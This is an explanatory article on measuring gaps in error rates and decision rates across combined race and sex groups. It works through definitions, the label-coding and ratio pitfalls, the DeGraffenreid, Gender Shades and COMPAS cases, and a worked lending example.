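# Measuring error-rate and decision-rate gaps across race and sex groups

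## The three rates and the reason for combining race with sex

Many organisations use software to make or recommend yes-or-no decisions about people. A bank's system approves or refuses loans, a court's risk tool informs bail decisions, and an employer's screening program picks applicants to interview. Algorithmic fairness is the field that studies whether such systems treat some groups of people worse than others. Much of this research compares proportions between groups, mainly these three: the share of deserving cases that a system rejects, the share of undeserving cases that it approves, and the share of all cases that it approves. The arithmetic is the same whether a person, a points formula or a neural network makes the decision.

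Analysts have usually compared these proportions for one attribute at a time, comparing Black people with white people or women with men. Both comparisons can show little or no gap even when a system treats one subgroup, such as Black women, very differently from everyone else.

### Four counts and three rates

Each case has a true label and a decision. The positive label is the outcome coded as 1 in the data. In lending, that might be repaying the loan. In reoffending data, it is often a new arrest, so "positive" does not mean "good", nor does it indicate which decision people would want for themselves. Sorting the cases by true label and decision gives four counts.

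| | System decides positively | System decides negatively |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly positive** | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| **Truly negative** | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

Everything else follows from these counts:

- False negative rate (FNR) = FN / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)
- Positive decision rate (PDR), or selection rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)
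- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

The three rates have different denominators. The false negative rate uses only the top row of the table and the false positive rate only the bottom row, so each describes how the system treats people with the same true label. The positive decision rate uses the whole table but ignores the true labels, so an analyst can compute it without knowing them. This helps because the true label is often missing for people the system turned down. For example, nobody observes whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Many papers report the true positive rate, which is 1 − FNR, so a gap between groups has the same size in both rates but the opposite sign.

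### Three criteria of equality

Equality in each of these rates has a name. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the standard formulas, where Ŷ is the decision, Y is the true label and A is the group.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the positive decision rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), to be the same for every group a, regardless of the true labels.

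Equal opportunity requires equal false negative rates, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) is the same for every group. It prevents a classifier from missing people with Y = 1 more often in one group than in another.

Equalized odds adds equal false positive rates to that requirement. This also protects people whose true outcome is negative, which matters most where a positive decision does harm, as when a court tool wrongly predicts that someone will reoffend.

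The last two criteria come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Other papers may use the names differently. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, so the formula is a more reliable guide than the label when comparing papers.

A system can meet one criterion and fail the others badly. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a page in the documentation of an open-source Python library for measuring such gaps, contains a toy data set of 18 cases in three groups. Sorting the cases into the two-by-two table gives these figures:

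| Group | TP | FN | FP | TN | PDR | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| b | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| c | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 67% |

Groups b and c have the same positive decision rate, so demographic parity holds between them. Yet the system misses 60% of the truly positive people in group c against 40% in group b, and wrongly accepts two of the three truly negative people in group c against none in group b. (Group b has only one truly negative person, so its rate of zero is worth very little as evidence.)

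Base rates explain why the criteria pull apart. The definitions above imply that

PDR = base rate × (1 − FNR) + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

If two groups have identical error rates but base rates b₁ and b₂, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives a gap in positive decision rates of (b₁ − b₂) × (1 − FNR − FPR). With an FNR of 10%, an FPR of 20% and base rates of 60% and 40%, the system accepts 62% of one group and 48% of the other, a gap of 14 points. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if FNR and FPR add up to 1, in which case the system accepts truly positive and truly negative people equally often and its decisions don't help distinguish them. A flawless system satisfies equalized odds, but its positive decision rates differ by the full difference in base rates. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) motivates equalized odds on the grounds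 that, unlike demographic parity, it does not rule out a perfectly accurate classifier when base rates differ.

Which criterion deserves more weight depends largely on how far one trusts the labels. Equalized odds treats the labels as correct, so if they record who got arrested and not who committed a crime, equal error rates may only pass on the bias of the policing. Fairlearn suggests demographic parity for data with known biases of this kind, and also for data that accurately describe an unjust state of affairs. But demographic parity can hide a different problem, as the same page shows with an example from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. A company hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen group then performs worse on the job, which gives the company an apparent reason to distrust that group. An analyst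 who measured only the positive decision rate would miss the problem. The error rates would reveal it if the labels are reasonably accurate, which is a reason to measure all three rates.

### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

Legal scholars objected to comparing groups on one attribute at a time well before computer scientists did. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that American courts treated race and sex separately. They tended to judge race discrimination by the experiences of Black men and sex discrimination by those of white women, so Black women could expect protection only to the extent that their experiences matched those of either group.

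Crenshaw's leading example was a suit by five Black women against General Motors and their union over layoffs at an assembly plant in St. Louis. The employment figures come from the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 it had 155 Black women among about 8,500 employees, in a metropolitan area where Black women made up nearly 22% of the population. In January 1974 the plant cut its workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, because of a recession. The union contract required the company to lay off the most recent hires first, and the layoffs reached workers hired after 24 May 1968, including every Black woman at the plant except the janitor.

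The decision rate here is the layoff rate, which was roughly 25% for the plant as a whole and over 99% for Black women. The women argued that the seniority rule continued the effects of the company's earlier refusal to hire them.

The plaintiffs lost in the first court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), Judge Wangelin allowed them to claim "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". On sex, the judge observed that General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Those women were white, and none of the women who made seats and upholstery in the plant's cushion room was Black. On race, the judge recommended merging the claim with another suit against the same employer, which the plaintiffs resisted because theirs was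 not purely a race claim. As Crenshaw quotes the opinion, the judge also feared a stream of new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

The reasoning on sex is that the company did not exclude women because it hired some. This is a comparison of pooled rates, which do not show the complete absence of Black women from the cushion room.

*DeGraffenreid* illustrates a way of thinking better than it represents settled law. The Eighth Circuit declined to endorse all of the district court's reasoning. After two new Supreme Court decisions on seniority systems, it upheld part of the result on different grounds and reversed the rest. Crenshaw acknowledges that other courts, including the Fifth Circuit in *Jefferies v. Harris Community Action Association* (1980), held that Black women are protected as Black women, though even those courts seemed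 to regard the claims as departures from the standard case.

Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a person standing in the middle may be hit from one direction or from several at once. Similarly, Black women may face the discrimination that white women face, the discrimination that Black men face, both together, or discrimination directed at Black women in particular. For measurement, it helps to separate two claims in this argument. The first is that figures for Black people and figures for women are not enough to work out how Black women fare. This is a point of arithmetic and holds for any data. The second is that the combined harm is, in Crenshaw's words, "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". This is an empirical claim that may be true of some systems and not others, and testing it requires more than computing the four rates.

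Splitting the population into finer groups also leaves fewer people in each, which makes it easier to attribute a gap to chance. Another of Crenshaw's cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, shows this problem. A Black woman alleged that her employer discriminated in promotions. From 1976 to 1979, White men held between 70.3% and 76.8% of first-level supervisory posts, and Black women held between 0 and 2.2%. (These are shares of the posts, not promotion rates, so they depend on how many people of each group worked there.) The court refused to let the plaintiff represent all women or all Black employees, and restricted her to statistics on Black women alone. It then found her evidence of unequal impact insufficient, partly because promoting just two Black women would have brought their share up to the expected level.

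### A gap that neither attribute shows

The smallest numerical example needs four groups of equal size and a system with these approval rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **White** | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| **Both races** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares Black with white applicants finds a rate of 50% for both groups, and comparing men with women gives the same result. Demographic parity therefore holds exactly on race and on sex when each is measured separately, but the range across the four race-sex groups, the highest rate minus the lowest, is 60 points.

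Numbers other than 80 and 20 can also produce equal pooled rates. With groups of equal size, the rate for Black applicants is the mean of the rates for Black men and Black women, and the other three pooled rates are means of the same kind. If all four groups start at 50%, we can add x points for Black men and white women and subtract x points for Black women and white men. Each pooled rate combines one group that went up and one that went down by the same amount, so it stays at 50%. The table above has x = 30, but x can be anything from 0 to 50. The range across groups can therefore be anything from 0 to 100 points, and an auditor who checks race and sex separately would not notice.

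Kearns and colleagues use the extreme case of a classifier that accepts all Black men and all white women and nobody else. They coined the term "fairness gerrymandering" for this kind of pattern, by analogy with drawing electoral districts to favour one side, and note that it can be intentional or accidental. The pattern can also occur in error rates. If half of each group is truly positive, the same classifier has a false positive rate of 50% for each race and each sex, but 100% for Black men and white women and 0% for the other two groups. Exact cancellation is contrived, but partial cancellation is realistic, and Kearns and colleagues report that standard learning methods produced similar violations on real data.

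One reason to stop at two attributes is that the number of groups grows quickly. Kearns and colleagues count 2^d groups for d protected attributes, so the 18 attributes in one of their experiments would give 262,144. An auditor also can't insist on equality for every conceivable set of people, because any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it was mistaken about. The groups therefore have to come from attributes chosen beforehand. Crossing race with sex gives eight groups for four racial categories, few enough to inspect one by one.

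That makes it possible to avoid a compromise that longer lists of groups often require. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. In the table above, every group scores 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. But a group that forms 2% of the population, and that the system rejects entirely while approving half of all applicants, scores only 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01. The weighting keeps tiny groups with unreliable rates from dominating an audit, but it also makes severe treatment of a small minority look minor, which is a problem if small minorities are the reason for the audit.

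### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known early measurement of this kind, tested three commercial products that label a photographed face as male or female and broke down their errors by combinations of skin type and sex.

Buolamwini and Gebru needed new data because two existing collections of faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, who made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A's 500 people, or about 22 individuals, so a single mistake would shift their error rate by more than four percentage points. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the high share of women in their parliaments and for the contrast in skin colour. A dermatologist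 determined each person's type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point classification of skin, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The highest error rate for that group was 34.7%. For lighter-skinned men, no product exceeded 0.8%.

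The study differs from an audit of loans or bail in two ways. It used skin type in place of race, because skin colour varies widely within a racial label and racial categories differ between countries. Also, sex was both what the software predicted and one of the attributes that defined the groups. If "female" is the positive label, every woman in the data is truly positive and every man truly negative, so the women's error rates are false negative rates and the men's are false positive rates. Comparing darker-skinned with lighter-skinned women therefore compares two false negative rates, but the famous contrast between 34.7% and 0.8% compares a false negative rate with a false positive rate. That contrast fairly describes who was mislabelled, but it is not a gap in either rate as defined above.

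The figures describe three products from before February 2018, so they can't be assumed to hold for current software. The method is still useful, though auditors have been slow to adopt it. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that the disparities in Gender Shades were larger than the sum of the separate disparities by skin tone and by gender, and that recent bias audits still mostly ignore intersections.

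## Deciding which label is desirable and which error does harm

A bank can code either repayment or default as 1 in its loan records. If repayment is 1, a positive decision is an approval. If default is 1, a positive decision is a prediction of default, which leads to a refusal. Refusing someone who would have repaid is therefore a false negative under the first coding and a false positive under the second. The applicant loses the loan either way, so a "false positive rate gap" in a lending audit is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which outcome the bank coded as 1.

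### What a swap does to the rates

Swapping the codes turns every true positive into a true negative and every false negative into a false positive, and the reverse. If a prime marks the counts after the swap, then TP′ = TN, TN′ = TP, FN′ = FP and FP′ = FN. Putting these into the definitions, with N for the total number of cases, gives

- FNR′ = FN′ / (TP′ + FN′) = FP / (TN + FP) = FPR
- FPR′ = FP′ / (FP′ + TN′) = FN / (FN + TP) = FNR
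- PDR′ = (TP′ + FP′) / N = (TN + FN) / N = 1 − PDR

The two error rates exchange names and the positive decision rate becomes its complement, as does the base rate.

This holds only if the analyst swaps the true label and the decision together. If 1 means "defaulted" in one column and "approved" in the other, a "false negative" is a defaulter whom the bank refused, and the "false negative rate" measures how often the bank correctly refused defaulters.

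Differences between groups keep their size when the coding of the labels is reversed. If two groups have approval rates p₁ and p₂, their refusal rates differ by (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = −(p₁ − p₂). The range across many groups doesn't change either, since the group with the highest approval rate has the lowest refusal rate. The standard deviation also stays the same, because each group's rate r becomes 1 − r and the mean m becomes 1 − m, so each group's difference from the mean only changes sign, and squaring removes the sign. Differences in error rates keep their size too, but the false negative rates under one coding are the false positive rates under the other, so their ranges switch places.

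Hertweck and Heitz, in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, say that using rejection rates instead of approval rates adds no information and only frames the question differently. This is true for checking whether two groups have equal rates or how many percentage points apart they are, but not for comparing the ratio of their rates.

### Why ratios depend on the label

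| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Smaller rate ÷ larger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All applicants approved** | 50% | 62% | 12 points | 0.806 |
| **All applicants refused** | 50% | 38% | 12 points | 0.76 |
| **Repayers approved** | 70% | 90% | 20 points | 0.78 |
| **Repayers refused** | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 0.33 |

The first two rows describe the same decisions. The approval ratio of 0.806 passes the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for employment selection under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but the refusal ratio of 0.76 would fail the same threshold. From the last two rows, an analyst could correctly report either that the bank approves creditworthy people in group A 22% less often than those in group B or that it wrongly refuses them three times as often.

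The approval ratio and the refusal ratio are equally extreme only if the groups' approval rates are equal or add up to 100%. If the approval rates add up to more than 100%, the refusal ratio is more extreme, and if they add up to less, the approval ratio is. The contrast between the two kinds of ratio is therefore greatest for accurate systems. False negative rates of 1% and 3% differ threefold, but the matching true positive rates of 99% and 97% have a ratio of 0.98.

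Switching from the favourable to the adverse outcome inverts an odds ratio. The odds of approval are the approval rate divided by the refusal rate, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. Scanlan (2013), in *Measuring Health and Healthcare Disparities*, gives the example of favourable rates of 80% and 63%, which yield an odds ratio of 2.35. Counting the adverse outcome, with the groups in the same order, yields 0.43, which is 1 divided by 2.35. An analyst can work out either odds ratio from the other without knowing the underlying rates, which is not possible with a ratio of rates.

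### The argument in health research

Health researchers faced this problem long before anyone audited algorithms. The biostatistician Mindel Sheps wrote about it in her 1958 paper *Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?* The US National Center for Health Statistics took a position on it in *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities* (Keppel, Pamuk and colleagues, 2005), which used mammograms as an example. In 2000, 72% of non-Hispanic white women aged 40 and over had had a mammogram within the previous two years, compared with 62% of Hispanic women. The gap is 10 points whether one counts women with or without a recent mammogram, but the relative gap depends on which group is counted. Non-Hispanic white women were 16.1% more likely to have had one and 26.3% less likely to have gone without.

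The choice of which outcome to count can also reverse the apparent trend in a disparity. Between 1990 and 1998, the share of women with a recent mammogram rose in both groups, and the gap barely changed, from 7.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The relative difference in having a mammogram fell from 16.6% to 13.0%, while the relative difference in not having one grew from 13.7% to 19.6%. Keppel and colleagues recommended expressing every indicator as an adverse event when comparing relative disparities across indicators, and reporting absolute differences alongside relative ones.

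Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, objected that such a convention makes results consistent without making them meaningful. Scanlan gives the example of a test that 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. The disadvantaged group fails 1.85 times as often, and the advantaged group passes 1.27 times as often. If the examiner lowers the pass mark so that only 5% and 13% fail, the failure ratio rises to 2.60 and the pass ratio falls to 1.09, though nobody's ability has changed. As an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between groups in experiencing it tends to grow, and the relative difference in avoiding it tends to shrink. A lender that relaxes its standards for everyone can therefore expect its refusal ratio to look worse and its approval ratio to look better. Scanlan complained that US regulators pressed mortgage lenders to reduce adverse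 outcomes in the hope of shrinking the relative racial difference in them, when this tends to enlarge it.

A second example of Scanlan's compares four imaginary employers who hire from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group.

| Employer | Advantaged group hired | Disadvantaged group hired | Hiring ratio | Rejection ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0% | 9.0% | 2.22 | 1.14 | 11.0 points |
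| B | 40.0% | 22.6% | 1.77 | 1.29 | 17.4 points |
| C | 70.0% | 51.0% | 1.37 | 1.63 | 19.0 points |
| D | 80.0% | 63.4% | 1.26 | 1.83 | 16.6 points |

The hiring ratio ranks the employers A, B, C, D from most to least unequal, and the rejection ratio ranks them D, C, B, A, when both ratios have the larger rate on top. The percentage-point difference ranks them C, B, D, A, and the odds ratio gives a fourth order. Scanlan generated all four employers' rates from the same pair of bell-shaped score distributions, with averages half a standard deviation apart, and changed only the cutoff. Scanlan concludes that the sound measure is the distance between the averages, estimated from the two rates, which is 0.5 standard deviations for every employer.

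The criticism of ratios is hard to answer, and it also applies to differences in percentage points. A difference stays the same size when the label changes, but it still depends on how common the outcome is, so the same underlying scores can produce a gap of 11 points at a selective employer and 19 points at a lenient one. Scanlan's own measure is limited too, because it assumes that the scores follow bell curves, which Scanlan concedes analysts can rarely be sure of, and because it is suited to a question about causes. Someone who wants to know how many people lose out will still want the difference. If each employer hired disadvantaged applicants at the other group's rate, 19 more of every 100 would get a job at employer C, but only 11 more would at employer A.

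Shannin and Brumback (2022), in *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, offer a more practical solution. They compared deaths among COVID-19 patients in Mexico and Italy in mid-2020, ignoring other differences between the countries to keep the example simple. Among patients in their forties, 7.5% died in Mexico and 0.9% in Italy, a ratio of 8.33. Among those in their sixties, 25.3% died in Mexico and 10.6% in Italy, a ratio of 2.39. The ratio of death rates shows a larger effect of being treated in Mexico for the younger patients. The ratio of survival rates and the difference in death rates (6.6 points for the younger patients, 14.7 for the older) show a larger effect for the older ones. Shannin and Brumback also proved that if the ratio for an outcome and the ratio for its opposite agree about which of two comparisons shows the larger effect, the difference and the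 odds ratio agree as well. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's gap grew between two years can therefore compute both the approval ratio and the refusal ratio. If both show the gap growing, or both show it shrinking, the direction doesn't depend on which of these four measures the auditor uses. If they disagree, the auditor has to say which measure the conclusion relies on. Shannin and Brumback most strongly recommend publishing the underlying rates, from which readers can calculate all four measures.

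### Which error harms the person

The analyst has to decide which label is desirable, because the arithmetic doesn't determine it. For many decisions, the answer depends on whether the decision is assistive or punitive. An assistive decision gives people something they want, such as a loan, a scholarship or a job interview, and the error that harms them is a wrongful refusal. A punitive decision imposes something on people, such as detention or a fraud investigation, and the harmful error is imposing it on someone who did nothing to warrant it. Data sets for assistive decisions often code the deserving cases as 1, so the harmful error is a false negative. Data sets for punitive decisions usually code the offence as 1, so the harmful error is a false positive. A lending audit may therefore concentrate on false negatives and a bail audit on false positives, even though both are about the same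 kind of wrong.

One way to keep the gap's sign consistent is to count undesirable decisions, however the labels are coded, and subtract the reference group's rate from the comparison group's. A positive gap then means the comparison group does worse.

| Share who receive the undesirable decision, among | If 1 is the desirable label | If 1 is the undesirable label |
|---|---|---|
| **everyone** | 1 − PDR | PDR |
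| **people who merit the desirable decision** | FNR | FPR |
| **people who do not merit it** | 1 − FPR | 1 − FNR |

For example, if approval is coded as 1 and the false positive rate is 10% for a group and 25% for the reference group, the gap in the last row is +15 points. The bank approves a smaller share of this group's future defaulters, so it treats them more strictly than those in the reference group. The conventional difference in false positive rates would be −15 points, which a reader could easily mistake for a result that favors the group.

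People are also most likely to disagree about the sign in the last row. Someone who gets a loan and can't repay it may ruin their credit record or lose their house, so it is debatable whether approval helped them. Hertweck and Heitz think it may be legitimate to refuse a loan to someone who cannot repay it, even if that is not the person's fault. An auditor who thinks unaffordable loans are the greater danger should reverse the sign and say so. Lenders have at times targeted particular groups with loans that the borrowers could not afford, and in such a market a high approval rate among future defaulters is a reason for concern.

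A visit from child-welfare services is harder to classify as desirable or undesirable because it affects more than one person. Parents may experience it as an accusation and fear losing their children, but a child in danger is harmed if no visit takes place. A screening tool that flags too many families in one group and misses too many endangered children in another harms both groups, and treating a single label as desirable would account for only one of these harms.

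Whether an extra medical test is desirable depends on whether the patient is ill, which is what the test is meant to find out. An ill person benefits from it, but a healthy person gets expense, worry and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy. Failing to test an ill person and testing a healthy one both harm the patient, so a higher rate of either error is worse for the group, and the sign convention has to treat them alike. It is not obvious which group a gap in the share of people tested favors. The two error rates need reporting instead, each with a sentence on whom the error hurts.

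A flawed true label can hide the harmful error. Hertweck and Heitz imagine bank clerks who are more lenient about repayment deadlines with men than with women. The records then list some women as defaulters who would have been listed as repayers if they were men. If the bank later refuses similar women, those refusals count as correct decisions, so the women's false negative rate excludes them.

### Setting the favourable label in software

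Users have to specify which label is desirable, because fairness software can't infer this from a column of zeros and ones. IBM's *Watson OpenScale fairness metrics*, the documentation of a tool for monitoring deployed models, classifies outcomes as favourable or unfavourable and separates people into a monitored group and a reference group. The tool's main score, which IBM calls disparate impact, is the monitored group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the reference group's. In IBM's example, a credit model assigns "no risk" to 80% of the monitored group and 100% of the reference group, for a score of 80%.

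If the user enters "risk" as the favourable outcome by mistake, the rates become 20% and 0%, and the formula divides by zero, which the user could notice. The mistake is harder to notice with the approval rates of 50% and 62% from the earlier table, where the correct setting gives 0.806 and the wrong one gives 0.50 / 0.38 = 1.32. The group that the bank refuses more often then appears to have a 32% advantage, and an alert set for ratios below 0.8 won't go off however much higher that group's refusal rate becomes.

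The sign of a difference needs checking too. IBM defines the statistical parity difference as the monitored group's favourable rate minus the reference group's, which is −20 points in its own example. But IBM also says that a value below zero means a higher benefit for the monitored group, the reverse of what the formula implies. In the same documentation, a positive difference in false negative rates is bad for the monitored group, while a positive difference in favourable rates is good for it. It is sensible to test any such tool first on a few invented cases with obvious answers. Wording raises the same issue in tests of language models, since "yes" is the desirable answer to "Should the bank approve this loan?" and the undesirable one to "Should the bank refuse it?"

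### COMPAS by race

The best-known dispute over these rates concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Judges in Broward County, Florida, saw the scores when they decided whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 with later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as the positive outcome and a score of 5 or more as a positive prediction. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, labels those scores medium or high risk.

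The positive label is thus the one that no defendant wants. In ProPublica's terms, the false positive rate was 44.85% for Black defendants and 23.45% for white defendants, and the false negative rate was 27.99% and 47.72%. On a quick reading the errors seem to balance, with one worse for Black defendants and the other worse for white defendants. Counting undesirable decisions gives a different impression:

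| Share rated medium or high risk, among | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **everyone** | 2,174 of 3,696 (58.82%) | 854 of 2,454 (34.80%) | +24.0 points |
| **those not arrested again** | 805 of 1,795 (44.85%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.45%) | +21.4 points |
| **those arrested again** | 1,369 of 1,901 (72.01%) | 505 of 966 (52.28%) | +19.7 points |

All three gaps disadvantage Black defendants, who received the worse rating more often than White defendants whether or not they were arrested again. White defendants had a higher false negative rate, meaning that a larger share of those who were arrested again had been rated low risk. This error may endanger the public, but it favours the defendant.

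ProPublica reported that Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk rating. With low risk as the positive label, the same Black defendants were 28% less likely than their white counterparts to get the correct low rating (55.15% against 76.55%). When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as higher risk, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The ratio rose from about 1.9 to about 3, while the difference shrank from 21 percentage points to 11. Scanlan describes this pattern, which makes "three times as likely" weak evidence that the tool is more biased at the top of its scale.

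A mistake in ProPublica's data raised the apparent two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, according to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Each of those error rates covers only people with the same true label, so a surplus of reoffenders in the data need not distort them.

Northpointe answered that its scores were equally predictive for both races. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. The company argued that an unbiased score should be expected to produce unequal error rates when groups differ in their risk, and that ProPublica's error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so it is more useful for a judge to know how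 often people with that score reoffend. ProPublica replied with a comment from the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective, but "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased". Both sets of figures are correct, but Northpointe's are percentages of the people given a particular rating, while ProPublica's are percentages of the people who did or did not reoffend. When base rates differ, an imperfect score generally can't equalise all of these figures at once.

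ProPublica itself got this wrong in its reply, which described the 45% and 23% as shares of the defendants rated higher risk. They are shares of the defendants who were not arrested again. Among those rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants were not arrested again, which reverses the comparison.

Northpointe's defence is also weaker for sex than for race. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with the same rating. A judge who interprets the rating the same way for both sexes will overestimate how likely these women are to reoffend.

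### COMPAS by race and sex

*Equal Confusion Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) breaks down a separate COMPAS score, for violent reoffending, by race and sex together. Its data, drawn from ProPublica's, cover 4,020 defendants, 652 of whom were charged with a violent offence within two years. The rates below, for the four largest groups, are computed from the published counts.

| Group | Non-reoffenders rated higher risk | Reoffenders rated low risk | All rated higher risk | All rated low risk |
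|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Black men** | 387 of 1,168 (33.1%) | 126 of 357 (35.3%) | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| **White men** | 157 of 972 (16.2%) | 95 of 151 (62.9%) | 19.0% | 81.0% |
| **Black women** | 81 of 346 (23.4%) | 28 of 47 (59.6%) | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| **White women** | 41 of 313 (13.1%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 14.6% | 85.4% |

If reoffending is the positive label, the first column of percentages is the false positive rate and the second is the false negative rate. If "low risk" is the positive label, the names are swapped. The first column's range (20.0 points) and standard deviation (8.9 points) stay the same, but the ratios between groups' decision rates depend on which label is positive. Black women received a low-risk rating 0.87 times as often as white women, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but white women received a higher-risk rating only 0.57 times as often as Black women,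 which is below it.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris's own test doesn't require choosing a desirable label. They sort every defendant by group and by outcome (true positive, false negative, false positive or true negative), and compare the counts with those expected if every group had the same mix of outcomes. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, then measures how strongly group and outcome are related. It was 0.12 for sex, 0.13 for race and 0.16 for race and sex combined, which they class as small but statistically significant. Swapping the labels only renames the four outcomes, so the statistic stays the same. For the same reason, it doesn't show which group is worse off, and Gursoy and Kakadiaris had to go back to the separate counts for that.

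Their write-up shows how easily labels get reversed at this stage. The list of variables codes both a "risky" prediction and an actual non-recidivist as 1, which contradicts the tables and would turn correct ratings into errors. Elsewhere, the text gives 69% as the share of Black non-reoffenders wrongly rated risky, but 69% were rated correctly and 31% wrongly.

The counts also suggest that the tool disadvantages Black women. Their rate of wrongful higher-risk ratings is 10.3 points higher than white women's, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if the true rates were equal. The corresponding gap between Black and white men is larger, at 17.0 points. Gursoy and Kakadiaris suggest that the disadvantage of Black defendants lies with the men, because the women's counts do not differ significantly from the expected counts. Among Black women who did not reoffend,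 81 were rated higher risk, against an expected 74. But the expected counts come from the whole sample, and 38% of it is Black men, whom the tool flags most often.

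## Forming the groups and computing their rates

The rates for combined groups come from the same four counts as before, taken separately for each combination of race and sex. Suppose a bank receives 2,100 applications for one kind of loan. The positive decision is "approve" and the positive true label is "would repay", so refusing an applicant who would repay is a false negative. Because the bank is invented, the table can also show how many refused applicants would have repaid.

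| Group | Applicants | Would repay | Of these, approved | Would not repay | Of these, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White men** | 1,000 | 600 | 540 | 400 | 80 |
| **White women** | 800 | 480 | 432 | 320 | 48 |
| **Black men** | 200 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 15 |
| **Black women** | 100 | 50 | 35 | 50 | 5 |

Dividing these counts gives the rates.

| Group | FNR | FPR | PDR | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
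| **White men** | 60 / 600 = 10% | 80 / 400 = 20% | 620 / 1,000 = 62% | 60% |
| **White women** | 48 / 480 = 10% | 48 / 320 = 15% | 480 / 800 = 60% | 60% |
| **Black men** | 15 / 100 = 15% | 15 / 100 = 15% | 100 / 200 = 50% | 50% |
| **Black women** | 15 / 50 = 30% | 5 / 50 = 10% | 40 / 100 = 40% | 50% |

The bank wrongly refuses 30% of creditworthy Black women, three times the rate for white women and twice the rate for Black men. Among applicants who would not repay, it is also strictest with Black women, approving 10% of them compared with 20% of white men.

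### What the single-attribute rates hide

An analyst who looks at one attribute at a time gets these figures from the same applications:

| Group | FNR | FPR | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 75 / 700 = 10.7% | 95 / 500 = 19.0% | 720 / 1,200 = 60.0% |
| **Women** | 63 / 530 = 11.9% | 53 / 370 = 14.3% | 520 / 900 = 57.8% |
| **White** | 108 / 1,080 = 10.0% | 128 / 720 = 17.8% | 1,100 / 1,800 = 61.1% |
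| **Black** | 30 / 150 = 20.0% | 20 / 150 = 13.3% | 140 / 300 = 46.7% |

By sex, the false negative rates differ by only 1.2 points, and nothing suggests that the bank turns away 30% of the creditworthy applicants in one group. The earlier example with approval rates of 80% and 20% hid its gaps because opposite effects cancelled out. Here, no group of women has an offsetting advantage. Black women are simply too few to affect the average much. A pooled rate is a weighted average of the group rates, and for the false negative rate the weights are each group's share of the truly positive cases:

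FNR for women = (480 / 530) × 10% + (50 / 530) × 30% = 11.9%.

The rate for all women would be 9.1% if the bank refused no creditworthy Black women and only 18.5% if it refused every one of them.

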